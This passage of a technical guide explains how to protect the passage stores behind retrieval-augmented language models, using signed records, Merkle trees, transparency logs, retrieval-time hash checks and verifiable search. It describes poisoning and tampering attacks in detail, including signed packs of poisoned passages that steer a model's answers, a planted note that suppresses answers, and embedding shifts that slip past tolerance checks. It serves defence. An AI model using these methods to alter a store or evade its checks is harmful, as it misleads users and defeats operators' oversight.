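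VectorPin is meant to reveal changes to an embedding or its source text, and RAGtrap is meant to find the supplier of a bad passage, so their records overlap only partly. The table shows a record for the tax passage, with the fields signed in each format.

| Field | Example for the tax passage | VectorPin | RAGtrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage hash | SHA-256 of the approved passage | Yes | Yes |
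| Document hash | SHA-256 of the saved page | No | No |
| Passage identifier | Deductions page, passage 3 | Optional | Yes |
| Collection identifier | Live tax guidance | Optional | No |
| Address and supplier | The page's address; the tax agency | No | Yes |
| Embedding hash and model | Hash of the number list; model name | Yes | No |
| Results of automatic checks | No hidden text found | No | Yes |
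| Extractor and splitter | Names, versions and settings | No | No |
| Reviewer | Name or staff number | No | No |
| Scope of review | Compared with the page; figures checked against the law | No | No |
| Time | When the operator made the record | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry | End of the tax year | No | No |

Both formats also identify the signing key so that a verifier can select the matching public key. VectorPin leaves this identifier outside the signed part, but changing it only makes the verifier try the wrong key. The verifier needs a list of trusted keys from a separate source, because an attacker can sign a false record with a new key and supply the matching public key.

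RAGtrap records a passage's address and supplier in separate fields because one supplier can have many pages. In Kapelinski and Kreutz's example record, for a passage from a page about Paris, one field holds the page's full address and the other holds the site's domain. If the site turns out to be compromised, the operator can use the domain to find everything the site supplied. The record also contains the results of two simple detectors, both "benign". The prototype records detector results but admits the passage regardless of them.

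VectorPin's entry for the embedding includes the number of dimensions and whether each number takes 32 or 64 bits, because the same list of numbers has different bytes at different precisions. The format also includes a version number, so a verifier can check whether it supports the rules for reading the record.

Neither format has standard fields for a review. However, VectorPin has an optional signed field called "extra" that can hold any labelled text entries, so an operator can record the review details there without changing the format.

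The scope of the review matters because people approve documents for different reasons. A privacy officer may approve the tax page because it contains no personal data, without looking at the figures. If the record contains only "approved", that approval will count as evidence for the $15,000 in a later trust score. A short fixed list of scopes, such as "extraction compared with page", "figures checked" and "privacy checked", lets a program tell them apart.

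Recording the extractor's name and version lets the operator find every affected passage when a fault is discovered. If version 4 turns out to drop footers, the operator can search for records made with it and send those documents back for review. The embedding settings are worth recording for the same reason. In *Signed but Steerable*, a follow-up to their study of knowledge packs, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) recommend including hashes of the embedding configuration and the exact revision of the model. The configuration should cover settings such as the length at which the model cuts off long text.

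An expiry date is useful when the law changes but the stored text does not. The $15,000 passage could expire at the end of the tax year, after which a matching hash would no longer count as a current approval. The right period varies by document, and a historical document may not need an expiry date. The computer checking the date must also have the right time, which an offline device may not.

If the ingestion program holds the only signing key, a reviewer's name in the record is weaker evidence of review than it appears. The signature shows only that the program entered the name, and anyone who controls the program can enter any name. Reviewers can avoid this problem by signing with their own keys. The operator can then add a second signature when the passage enters the store.

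### Tying a record to one entry

A genuine signed record can still be in the wrong collection. Suppose an archive collection contains a passage giving last year's deduction of $14,600, and only the collection's name shows that the figure is old. If someone copies the passage, its embedding and its record into the live collection, a check of the text hash, the embedding hash and the signature will still pass.

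Wanger acknowledges that a basic VectorPin record can move between entries in this way. An attacker still can't attach any text they like, because the passage and embedding must match the signed hashes. To guard against such moves, VectorPin reserves three names in the "extra" field, for the collection, the entry and the customer who owns the data. If the collection is signed as "tax archive", the copied record no longer matches the live collection.

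The checking program has to compare the signed identifiers with the place where it found the record. Wanger's six-step verification procedure doesn't include this comparison, so an operator who fills in the identifiers but runs only the standard steps gains nothing from them. Wanger expects most developers to mishandle a security feature placed in free-form metadata, and is considering making the identifiers ordinary fields in the next version.

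RAGtrap signs a passage identifier such as "doc-42::c3" but no collection identifier. This is enough if identifiers are unique across everything the operator runs. If two collections both number their documents from 1, each may contain a "doc-42::c3", and a record from one can be moved to the other.

Signed identifiers don't stop someone from restoring an earlier version of the same entry. If the live page said $14,600 last year and the operator kept the identifier when it updated the passage, the old record still names the right collection and entry. Signed identifiers also don't help when someone deletes a passage together with its record, since nothing remains to check. ThirdKey's *vectorpin 0.2.0*, the documentation for a later release, lists replaying and selectively deleting records among the abilities of the attackers it considers. A signature on each passage can't reveal either change,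 so the operator also needs a record of the whole store.

### One hash for many passages

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many records into one, called the root. Suppose the tax collection has four passages: A gives the $15,000 rule, B defines a single filer, C gives the exception for dependants and D explains how to claim. With H for SHA-256, the operator builds the tree in three steps:

1. Hash each record: a = H(0, record A), and likewise b, c and d.
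2. Hash the results in pairs: ab = H(1, a, b) and cd = H(1, c, d).
3. Hash the pair of pairs: root = H(1, ab, cd).

The 0 and 1 mark whether the input is a record or a pair of hashes, so nobody can present a pair as a record. *MutMem* (2026), a design for assistants' memory, also uses separate marks for this. Hashing the whole record means the root covers its identifiers, review details and expiry date as well as the passage's text.

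If someone changes A to $15,500 and updates its record to match, then a, ab and the root all change. The root also changes if someone removes a record, adds one or swaps two. An operator who has a trustworthy copy of the root can therefore detect any of these changes by rebuilding the tree from the store.

The tree also allows a check of one passage without the others. Suppose the retriever returns C. A checker receives C and its record, and confirms that the passage matches the hash in the record. It then needs only d and ab, with a note of the side on which each belongs:

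1. Compute c from C's record.
2. Combine c with d on its right to get cd.
3. Combine cd with ab on its left to get the root.
4. Compare the result with the trusted root.

The two supplied hashes are an inclusion proof. An attacker who altered C's record would have to find other hashes that lead to the same root, which is not feasible with SHA-256. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses the same method for organisations that share data without fully trusting each other. It gives the proof for one transaction in a list as four hashes, each marked "left" or "right".

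Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. *Merkle Tree Certificate Post-Quantum PKI for Kubernetes and Cloud-Native 5G/B5G Core* (2026) states that for *n* records, the proof has at most log₂(*n*) hashes, rounded up. For a store of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) passages, a proof takes 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that is 640 bytes, compared with about 33.6 million bytes for a list of every record's hash. Doubling the store adds only 32 bytes to the proof.

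The operator can save a proof beside each passage, but this works badly if the store changes often. Editing one passage changes its hash and every hash above it up to the root. Every other passage's proof includes one of these hashes, so those saved proofs fail against the new root. It is more efficient to save the tree itself, which takes about 67 megabytes for 1,048,576 passages, and produce a proof when a checker needs one. After an edit to one passage, the operator recomputes only 21 hashes.

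### Deleted passages and old copies

Inclusion proofs don't reveal a deletion. If someone removes passage C, the exception for dependants, a checker can still prove from the saved hashes that passage A belongs to the original tree. A model answering a dependant's question would then read the rule without its exception, and every passage it read would pass the check. To detect the deletion, a program has to rebuild the root from everything now in the store or compare the store's contents with the signed list of passages.

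A signature on the root prevents an attacker who lacks the key from substituting a new root, but the attacker can still restore last month's store along with last month's signed root, since the two match. Howard and colleagues allow for this in their own system by assuming that the computer hosting the data may roll back the stored files.

The operator therefore needs to sign a short statement for each version of the store, containing at least:

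- the collection identifier
- a version number that rises with every change
- the number of passages
- the root
- the date and an expiry date

The checker stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. If it has accepted version 42, it rejects a restored copy of version 37 even though the signature is valid. The checker must keep this number where restoring a backup won't overwrite it, otherwise the number goes back to 37 with everything else. A genuine recovery from backup then requires updating the old passages and issuing a new statement, version 43.

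A single signature has to cover all the items. *MemMark* (2026), a method for marking and tracing entries in an assistant's memory, stores identifiers for the agent, user and session in a header beside a Merkle root, but the signature in its formula covers only the root. Unless the records under the root repeat those identifiers, someone could change them in the header without invalidating the signature. Leaving a version number outside the signature would likewise let an attacker relabel version 37 as version 43.

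Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the difference version information makes. They tested nine kinds of bad update on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer. A basic checker that tested only the signature and file hashes rejected three: a pack signed with an unknown key, a pack with a modified passage and a pack with an index from a different build. It accepted the other six: an older pack, a reissue of the current pack, an expired pack, a pack built for a different embedding model and two packs signed with a key the publisher had withdrawn.

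A second checker also required a higher version number, an unexpired date, a current key and the right embedding model, and it rejected all nine. The extra tests added almost no time, with a median of 4.55 milliseconds per valid pack against 4.53 for the basic checker. The perfect score shows that the rules work as intended, but Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose the attacks themselves, so it is little guide to how the checker would handle unfamiliar attacks.

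They added one of the nine attacks only after finding a flaw in their first version of the second checker, a mistake that is easy to make again. The checker accepted a signature from any key it knew, but it checked only whether the publisher had withdrawn the key named in the manifest. An attacker with the withdrawn key could therefore sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest, and get the pack accepted. The corrected checker verifies the signature using only the named key.

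Version numbers also don't reveal that someone is withholding updates. A device that last received version 42 can't detect that version 43 exists if nobody delivers it. The expiry date limits how long this can continue, provided the device's clock is right.

### Showing the roots to outsiders

So far only the operator has kept the roots, so an operator who changes the tax figure can sign a new root for the changed store and delete the old one. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a list that its keeper can add entries to, but nobody can remove entries unnoticed because outsiders keep copies of the log's signed root. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that web browsers use to recognise websites (*Right to History*, 2026).

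The log is itself a Merkle tree. An inclusion proof shows that a given entry is in the log. A consistency proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, in the same order, with any new entries at the end. In the Merkle tree certificate paper's design, outside parties called cosigners check the consistency proof before signing the log's latest state.

A passage store can't use consistency proofs directly, because an operator has good reasons to replace or delete passages. The log should instead contain the signed statement about each version of the store. The operator can then correct the store as often as necessary, but each correction leaves a permanent entry in the log. *GECKO* (2025), a design for managing digital certificates, handles a similar problem with a second tree that lists the signed roots of its changing database in chronological order.

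Suppose an operator shows an auditor a version 42 with $15,000 and gives the retrieval system another version 42 with $15,500. If the auditor and the retrieval team compare the roots they received, they find two for the same version, each validly signed by the operator. This is why GECKO has observers exchange signed roots. A log that nobody outside the company reads gives much less protection, although a log kept by a separate department is better than one kept by the people who edit the store.

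The log only has to contain the roots, so publishing it doesn't reveal the documents, though it does reveal how often the store changes. The log also shows only that a change happened, so someone still has to compare the two versions to decide whether the change was right.

A timestamp from an outside authority is a lighter alternative. The operator sends the authority a hash of the root and receives a signed statement of the time. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026), an experiment on how language models write programs, protected its plan and files with Merkle roots and such timestamps, which a reader can check offline. These timestamps are stronger evidence than the time in a VectorPin record, which the signer enters and could backdate. But an operator could obtain timestamps for two different versions and show only the convenient one, so a timestamp alone doesn't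 replace the log.

### What the records cost

The cryptography takes little compute or storage. Kapelinski and Kreutz measured about 55.7 microseconds for each RAGtrap signature on one thread of an ordinary desktop processor. Each RAGtrap record takes 575 bytes, including a 64-byte signature. For a store of 1,048,576 passages, signing would take about a minute and the records would take up 603 megabytes, not counting the embeddings or the database's indexes. The review fields would add to the size, though long values such as extractor settings can be stored once in the document's entry instead of in every passage's record.

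They also timed HMAC, which produces a shorter tag from a secret key, at 29 microseconds. That saves 27 microseconds per passage, which isn't worth the security risk. HMAC uses the same key to create and check tags, so the retrieval server would need that key, and someone who broke into the server could use it to approve their own edits.

For comparison, the Raspberry Pi took almost 29 minutes to compute embeddings for 950 passages, or about 1.8 seconds each. The reviewer's time will cost far more than either. An operator short of money should reduce the number of documents that need a full review, and has no reason to skimp on hashes and signatures.

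### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature doesn't show that the text is true or that the signer was honest. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis demonstrated this by adding 150 poisoned passages to a pack of 950 and signing it with the publisher's current key. Both of their checkers accepted the pack. They tested a small model on 30 questions chosen because it had answered them correctly before. It now gave the attacker's answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one. Because the questions were selected this way and the poisoned passages made up a large share of the pack, the result doesn't estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

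Requiring several people to sign makes a stolen key or dishonest signer less dangerous. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis test packs in which one key is enough to add a passage, but changing or deleting an existing one takes signatures from a set number of editors. An insider would need help to replace $15,000 with $15,500, but could still add a new passage with the wrong figure, which the model would then receive alongside the right one. With the signature rule, version checks and a transparency log in place, the device rejected all 12 attacks the researchers tried on the update process.

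A signature also does not show that the parts of a record belong together. A VectorPin record contains a hash of the text and a hash of the embedding, and a dishonest signer can pair a harmless text with an embedding computed from something else. The reviewer would not notice, because an embedding is a list of several hundred numbers that people cannot interpret by reading. The search would then return the passage for unrelated questions.

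Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this with a note telling the model that the collection didn't contain the requested information. A checker recomputed each embedding and accepted small differences, since results vary slightly between computers and number formats. When the tolerance was wide enough for a common low-precision format, the false embedding brought the note into the top three passages for 94 of 100 questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. The safest remedy is for the operator to compute the embeddings from the approved text and ignore any that the supplier sends. This took the Raspberry Pi 73 seconds for 1,745 short passages with a small embedding model.

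A signature also can't fix problems that arose before signing, such as an extraction fault the reviewer missed. Wanger places these problems outside VectorPin's scope and suggests using other signing systems for the earlier steps.

The C2PA standard covers the source by attaching signed information to an image, video or audio file about the device that made it and any later edits. Wanger suggests the same approach for documents. In-toto covers the path from the source to the store. Each step, such as fetching, extracting or embedding, produces a signed statement, and a checker can use the chain of statements to confirm that the expected steps took place. Sigstore provides the signing for such systems. It uses short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity and records signatures in a transparency log. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that Sigstore's signing tool works on a complete file,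 so an operator could use it for the saved tax page or the signed root, but would still need separate records for the passages.

These systems help only where someone has adopted them. If the tax agency doesn't sign its pages, the record can show only that the loader received certain bytes from the agency's address at a certain time, so the operator should save the page and include its hash in the record.

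## Check stored passages against the record

The first version of Patil's RAGShield checked for dishonest insiders only when a document arrived, so it missed the in-place edits, which succeeded on 17.5% of 200 questions (95% confidence interval 12.9% to 23.4%). In another test, an attacker added 20 false documents as new arrivals. This attack succeeded on 11% of questions with no defence and on none with RAGShield.

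Running the same checks on the edited passages would probably not have helped, because the checks use embeddings. The contradiction check, for example, flags a new document whose similarity to an official one is between 0.55 and 0.92, since a false document is likely to cover the same topic in different words. The edited passages were almost identical to the originals, so their similarity was well above that range. Any edit changes a content hash, so the hashes would have changed for all 20. Patil proposes comparing stored passages with saved hashes and requiring a new signature for every change, but did not test either.

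### When to run the check

A program can compare a passage with its record when the passage enters the store, each time the retriever returns it, or during a scheduled check of the whole store.

| When | What the check can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Forged records and text altered on the way in | Every later change |
| Each retrieval | An altered passage, before the model reads it | Missing passages, and changes made after the check |
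| Scheduled sweep | Altered or missing passages anywhere in the store | Changes that someone makes and reverses between sweeps |

Checking passages at retrieval protects answers most directly and adds little time. Patil reports that hashing a document takes about 1 millisecond and verifying a signature takes 0.1 milliseconds. For five passages, that adds 5.5 milliseconds to a query that typically takes about 500 milliseconds. These figures are rough, partly because Patil's prototype used HMAC instead of real signatures.

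The operator still needs sweeps, because a check at retrieval covers only retrieved passages and cannot reveal that a passage was deleted. Wanger recommends a nightly or hourly sweep, which can also catch direct writes to the disk, restored backups and differences between copies of a database. The sweep has to cover every copy, since the retriever may read one that the checker did not.

If sweeps run on a predictable schedule, an insider can alter a passage between them. For example, if the sweep runs at 2:00 every night, the insider can change $15,000 to $15,500 at 2:30 and change it back at 1:30 the next morning. The false figure is available for retrieval for 23 hours, and neither sweep detects it. Irregular sweep times make this riskier, and checking passages at retrieval stops it.

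### The text that reaches the model

Suppose a program fetches a passage to check it, then fetches it again by its identifier to build the prompt. Anyone who edits the passage between the two reads gets the altered text past the check. Even without an attacker, the prompt can contain different text from what was checked if the checker reads from the database while the prompt builder reads from an out-of-date cache.

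The program must send the model the same bytes that it checked. It should read the passage once, hash that copy in memory and put the same copy in the prompt. If it uses VectorPin, it should send the NFC text, because that is what VectorPin hashes.

Later steps can change the text again, and even a well-meant change can alter the answer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tried to save time on a Raspberry Pi by keeping only the three best sentences of the retrieved text. The time per answer fell from 25.1 seconds to 8.6, but correct answers fell from 75% to 44%, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. The answer was still present in 96% of the shortened texts. A check at retrieval would not have detected the change, because the text was cut afterwards.

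The operator can check the passages in the finished prompt against their records. The prompt builder marks where each passage begins and ends, and a final program extracts each passage, hashes it and compares the hash with the one on record. This works when the earlier steps only reorder passages or add text around them. A passage that has been shortened or rewritten will not match any record. For questions where one word or figure matters, it is safer to skip shortening and rewriting and send the whole passage.

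### What VectorPin's verifier reports

Wanger requires VectorPin's verifier to distinguish several kinds of failure because they call for different responses. The table lists the main ones in the order the verifier tests for them.

| Outcome | What the verifier found | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown key | The record names a key that is not on the trusted list | Check whether someone removed the key too early, and otherwise treat the record as forged |
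| Invalid signature | The signature does not fit the record | Withdraw the passage and look for an intruder |
| Source mismatch | The text does not match the signed hash | Withdraw the passage and compare it with the approved copy |
| Altered vector | The embedding does not match the signed hash | Withdraw the passage and recompute its embedding from the approved text |
| Model mismatch | The record names a different embedding model from the one expected | Recompute the embedding with the right model |

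The verifier also has outcomes for an unsupported record version and for an embedding with the wrong number of dimensions.

Routine maintenance can cause an unknown key error. When an operator replaces a signing key, verifiers have to keep the old public key until every passage has a record signed with the new one. If the old key is removed earlier, all passages whose records still use it will fail verification at once.

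Wanger suggests that a source mismatch may be minor and need only a new record, because an ordinary change in the pipeline can cause one. But the edit from $15,000 to $15,500 also causes a source mismatch, and signing a new record for the stored text would approve the false figure. An operator should not automate that response, because someone has to compare the two texts before signing.

The order of the tests can also hide a problem. If an insider changes the text and recomputes its embedding, both hashes are wrong, but the verifier tests the text first and returns only "source mismatch". If an operator then restores only the text, the insider's embedding stays in place. The program should run the full check again after any repair.

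The verifier always tests the signature, but it tests the text and the embedding only if the calling program supplies them, so an "OK" may confirm only the signature. Wanger suggests that a program can check the signature alone at retrieval and leave the rest to the sweep. The verifier would then return "OK" for the altered tax passage until the next sweep, because the passage's signed record is unchanged. Hashing five passages takes about 5 milliseconds, so there is little reason not to check the text at retrieval too.

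VectorPin has no outcome for a passage without a record, so an insider could avoid all the failures above by deleting the record. The calling program has to treat a missing record as a separate result and must not let the passage through just because no test failed.

When a passage fails its check, Wanger advises removing it from retrieval, raising an alert and reloading it from its source. This lets anyone with write access suppress a passage with a small edit. For example, adding one space to the exception for dependants makes its check fail, and the model then receives the general rule without the exception. The program can prevent this by fetching the saved copy of the approved text, checking it against the record and sending that copy to the model.

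### Why the vector needs its own check

Altering a passage's embedding changes which searches return it, even though the text still matches its hash. An insider could move the embedding of the $15,000 passage so far from tax questions that no search returns it, or move the embedding of last year's $14,600 passage so that it ranks above the current one.

Hashing the embedding is enough if the search uses the same numbers that the operator signed, but many databases search a compressed copy. Wanger found that Qdrant, when set to search with 8-bit numbers, still returns the original numbers on request. Hashing those does not check the compressed copy that the search uses.

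The other method is to recompute the embedding from the text and compare the two, with some tolerance for differences between machines. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out how much freedom this gives an attacker. For each question, they compare its embedding with those of the correct passage and the nearest wrong one:

margin = angle to nearest wrong passage − angle to correct passage

If the checker accepts an embedding within an angle α of the recomputed one, the attacker can turn the wrong passage's embedding towards the question by α. The wrong passage then ranks first if it started less than α farther from the question than the correct passage. For example, suppose the correct passage is 40° from the question and the nearest wrong one is 45° away. A tolerance of 3° lets the attacker bring the wrong passage only to 42°, so the correct one stays first, but a tolerance of 8° lets the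 attacker bring it to 37°, which puts it ahead.

Margins are small, with a median of 5.2° across 3,648 questions about Wikipedia passages. Even requiring a cosine similarity of 0.999 allows an angle of 2.6°, and it left 25% of the questions open to attack. Requiring 0.99 left 75% open.

These shares probably overstate the harm. They apply to an attacker who targets one question at a time, and the nearest wrong passage is sometimes a near-copy of the correct one. Bringing in an unrelated passage is also harder. In the experiment with a false note, a requirement of 0.999 kept the note out of the top three results for 98 of 100 questions.

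Heavy compression leaves much more room for tampering, because it moves untampered embeddings too. In one compressed format of FAISS, a widely used search library, untampered embeddings moved by up to 38°, so a check had to tolerate shifts that large to avoid all false alarms. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis altered 60 entries, each aimed at one question, in a store of 57,638 financial documents. All 60 passed the check, and the attacker's document came first for 25% of the questions.

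The checker recomputes the embedding from the text, compresses it with the same settings, and compares the result with what the database holds. Small rounding differences rarely matter because nearby values usually compress to the same code. When a value is almost on the boundary between two codes, the checker accepts either one, then overwrites the stored code with its own so that an attacker can't choose which one is kept.

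This method caught all 60 altered entries and accepted every honest entry in samples from three hardware platforms. The second result is partly by design, since Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose the width of the boundary zone to fit those samples, so an operator should measure the differences between its own machines. The method also needs compression settings from a trusted source, and it does not protect the links between entries that some indexes use. An insider who cut those links could hide a passage without changing its text or its embedding.

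Recomputing embeddings takes far more computation than hashing. On the Raspberry Pi, checking eight passages a second this way slowed the language model by 23% to 31%. On a small device, this check therefore belongs in a sweep that runs while the model is idle.

### Databases that lack a built-in check

In May 2026, Wanger surveyed the documentation of seven vector stores: Qdrant, Pinecone, Weaviate, Milvus, Chroma, pgvector and FAISS. None had a built-in check that stored embeddings were unchanged, and none kept signed evidence of where the embeddings came from. Most could restrict logins and encrypt connections, and some logged access. An access log can help identify who wrote to the store, but it does not show whether a passage still matches the approved text.

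In a later paper, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also describe FAISS as providing storage formats and search but not integrity audits. That supports the survey for only one of the seven, and a software library like FAISS is where one would least expect such a feature. The other six may have changed since May, so an operator should read their current documentation before building a checker. Wanger also develops VectorPin and so has an interest in finding this gap, but any vendor could disprove the claim by pointing to the feature in its documentation.

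### Checking a sample

An operator with a large store might check a random sample of passages instead of all of them. If *K* of the *N* passages have changed and the sample contains *n*, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

P = 1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*

If 100 passages in a store of 1,000,000 have been altered, a random sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of missing any given one. The chance of missing all 100 is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of finding at least one is 63%. To raise that to 95%, the operator has to check about 30,000 passages.

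Sampling is much worse at finding a single edit. If only the tax passage has changed, a random sample of 10,000 passages has a 1% chance of including it, and the operator would have to check 950,000 passages for a 95% chance. Checking a new random sample of 10,000 every night would take 100 nights on average to find it. Going through the store in a fixed, secret order is guaranteed to reach it within 100 nights, but that is still far too long for a wrong tax figure to stay in use.

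Sampling saves little time when the store is in memory on the operator's own machine. At Patil's 1.1 milliseconds per document, checking a million passages one after another takes about 18 minutes, compared with 33 seconds for a sample of 30,000. The full check is probably quicker, because hashing 1,000 characters should take much less than a millisecond.

Sampling makes more sense when reading the store is slow or expensive. Suppose a hosted database lets the operator read 50 passages a second. A full sweep then takes more than five and a half hours, while a sample of 30,000 takes ten minutes. The operator could check every passage with a tax figure each night and sample the rest. If the sample turns up an altered passage, the operator should run a full sweep, since whatever changed that passage may have changed others.

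### Stores that another party runs

When another company runs the store, its staff have the same access as an insider. One defence is authenticated encryption, which hides the text and attaches a tag computed with a secret key. If someone without the key changes the encrypted data, decryption fails because the tag no longer matches. The company can still delete a passage or return an old encrypted copy with its old tag, so the operator also needs the signed list and version number.

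*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) proposes SAG, a system that encrypts private passages and their embeddings before storage. The paper offers proofs of SAG's confidentiality and integrity, but the design protects less against tampering than those proofs suggest. Public entries are unencrypted and carry an HMAC tag over the text and the embedding. The system checks this tag when it initialises a user, so a later change goes unnoticed until the next check.

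SAG encrypts its private entries with AES-CBC and stores no authentication tag over their contents. One of its two versions adds a hash of the decryption key to each private entry. The program can use this hash to confirm that it has the right key, but not to detect changes to the encrypted text.

AES-CBC encrypts text in blocks of 16 bytes. Changing a byte in one encrypted block scrambles that block when it is decrypted, but predictably changes the next one. An attacker who knows where the tax figure is could therefore turn $15,000 into $15,500 without the key, though the 16-byte block before it would become nonsense. SAG's key hash would still match. An encryption mode with a built-in tag, such as AES-GCM, would detect the change during decryption, and a content hash in the operator's own records would detect it afterwards.

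The proofs also assume that special hardware protects the keys while the system runs, and that the attacker can reach only the stored files. None of the eight poisoning attacks in the tests succeeded. That is encouraging for defence against outsiders, but it isn't evidence of protection against false documents uploaded by an authorised user, which SAG would encrypt like any others.

Zhou and colleagues report that processing one 512-character passage takes 1.6 seconds in total. Ten passages take 2.3 seconds in the simpler version and 6.4 in the version that derives each key from the previous one. Upload accounts for nearly all of this time. Encrypting texts this short is fast, so computing embeddings, which is part of the same step, probably takes most of the time.

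SAG decrypts a user's whole private collection before searching it. Decrypting ten passages takes less than 6 milliseconds, but if the time keeps rising at the measured rate, 100,000 passages would take about 23 seconds in the simpler version and 49 seconds in the other. Ten passages are a small basis for that estimate, but it suggests that SAG suits small personal collections better than an agency's archive.

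The operator can also ask the company to prove that it searched honestly. The company can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. The company first publishes a commitment to its index, a short value that fixes the index's contents much as a Merkle root does. It then proves that the passages it returned are the ones the agreed search method selects from that index. If the company skips the search or substitutes passages it prefers, it cannot produce a valid proof.

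*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports such proofs for a 37-gigabyte dataset. The company needs 96 seconds to produce a proof, and the customer needs 3 seconds to check it. That is too slow for someone waiting for an answer about a tax deduction, but a later audit could use the proof.

*V3DB* (2026) reduces the computation by having the company produce a proof only when a customer challenges a result. The arithmetic is similar to that for sampling a store, so if the company cheats on 1% of answers, 300 random challenges have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A company that cheats only on answers about the standard deduction would probably escape random challenges, so the customer should also challenge the answers that matter most.

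*Atlas* (2026) describes a faster method that may make it practical to prove every search. It works with HNSW, a common index in which a search follows links between nearby entries and visits only a small part of the store. The work needed for the proof depends on the length of that path. For a standard test set of one million entries, producing a proof took 0.8 seconds and checking it took 40 milliseconds. For 100 million entries, producing a proof took 2.0 seconds. These times are not directly comparable with VeriRAG's because the data differ, but a wait of one or two seconds is acceptable for many questions.

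A valid proof does not show that the index contains the text a reviewer approved. To check that, the customer has to compare the commitment or the returned passages with its own records. Fast search methods are also approximate, so a search can run exactly as agreed and still miss the best passage.

An operator who has a copy of the documents rarely needs these proofs. It can hash each returned passage in about a millisecond and repeat some searches on its own copy to see whether the company left anything out. The proofs are more useful when the company owns the documents and will not share them, as with a commercial legal database, because the customer would otherwise have to take the company's word.

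## Work out what a mismatch means

When a passage fails its hash check, the operator has to find out what changed and why. One night of maintenance can cause thousands of mismatches, and the model keeps using saved copies of the approved text while the operator sorts through them.

It makes sense to start with cheap tests that clear the harmless changes, so that people spend their time on the rest:

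1. Compare the stored and approved texts under a looser canonical form.
2. List the words that differ.
3. Look for an authorised update.
4. Extract the numbers, names, dates and negations from both texts and compare them.
5. Consult independent sources about any fact that differs.

Only the last step can show whether the new text is true.

### Clearing the harmless changes

A looser canonical form might turn curly quotation marks into straight ones, use one style of line ending and reduce each run of spaces to a single space. These steps would be risky in the strict hash, but they are less risky here because the strict hash has already failed to match and the program can log which step made the texts match. If the texts match in this form, the program can usually restore the approved bytes without asking anyone.

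Plain-text tables are an exception because two tabs in a row often stand for an empty cell, so collapsing them into one can hide that a figure has moved to another column. Zero-width characters are also worth checking, even when removing them makes the texts match, because ordinary maintenance has little reason to insert them in a single passage.

For passages that still differ, the program finds the longest sequence of words that both versions share in the same order, and lists everything else as deleted or inserted. For the tax passage, it lists "$15,000" as deleted and "$15,500" as inserted.

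The operator can learn more from these lists by comparing them across the store. If 40,000 passages lost the same footer on Tuesday night, a new extractor is the likely cause. But an insider could time an edit for that night and hope that a reviewer accepts the whole batch. To catch such an edit, the operator can remove the footer from the approved copies too and compare again. Passages that lost only their footer will now match, but a passage that also has a new tax figure will not.

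An authorised update explains a mismatch only if the stored text matches the hash in the new signed record. Suppose a reviewer approved a change to $15,750 but the store contains $15,500. The log shows an update to the right passage on the right day, so an operator may close the case even though nobody approved the stored text. The program should also compare the stored text's hash with those of earlier versions, because a match suggests a restored backup.

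### Finding the changes that matter

The fourth step picks out details that are likely to change an answer. The program should look for numbers, names, dates and words such as "not", "unless", "only" and "below". It has to keep them in order, because "Client indemnifies Contractor" and "Contractor indemnifies Client" contain the same names. If any of these details differ, the passage goes to the front of the queue.

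If a mismatched passage has no changed number, name, date or negation, its review can wait, but the program shouldn't clear it. Changing "may" to "must", for example, alters a rule without changing any of these.

When a reviewer consults other sources, two pages that copied the same agency press release count as one source. They can confirm what the agency announced, but both will repeat any mistake it made. The reviewer also has to check the date of each source, since an old page may have been right when it was published.

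The table lists common signals. Each one suggests a cause but doesn't prove it, and the passage should have a lower trust score until someone determines the cause.

| Signal | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Texts match under the looser form | Database migration or a re-saved file | Restore the approved bytes and log the change |
| The same difference appears in thousands of passages | New extractor or bulk replacement | Make the same change to the approved copies and investigate any that still differ |
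| Stored text matches an older signed record | Restored backup | Reload the current version |
| Stored text matches a newer signed record | Update that stopped halfway | Install the new record and embedding |
| Text is missing at one end and appears in the neighbouring passage | New splitter settings | Split again with the recorded settings, or review the new passages |
| Random characters or broken words | Disk damage or a decoding fault | Reload the approved copy and check the disk |
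| One number, name, date or negation differs, with no update on file | Tampering or a hurried manual edit | Keep the passage out of use, read the access log and consult other sources |
| Text has changed but the embedding still matches its signed hash | Someone wrote to the database directly | Find out which account did it and check its other edits |

### When the passages no longer line up

A word-level comparison needs the right pair of texts. If a new splitter has moved every cut, stored passage 3 may contain the end of approved passage 2 and most of approved passage 3, so the program has to find the approved text that the stored passage came from.

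A common method breaks each text into overlapping runs of three words and measures how many runs the two texts share:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of runs. The top of the fraction counts the runs in both sets, and the bottom counts the runs in either. A score of 1 means the sets are the same. The approved text with the highest score is probably the right match.

The score doesn't measure how harmful a change is, though. A passage of 150 words has 148 three-word runs, assuming none repeats. If the splitter starts and ends the passage 20 words later, the old and new versions share 128 of 168 runs, for a score of 0.76. If someone instead replaces $15,000 with $15,500, only three runs change, and the versions share 145 of 151, for a score of 0.96. An operator who investigated the lowest scores first would check the shifted passage before the one with the false figure.

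Once the program has found the right document, it can search the whole approved text for the stored passage. If the passage appears there word for word, the mismatch means only that the document was split in different places. Someone still needs to check that the new split hasn't put a rule and its exception in separate passages.

### Why embedding similarity is a poor alarm

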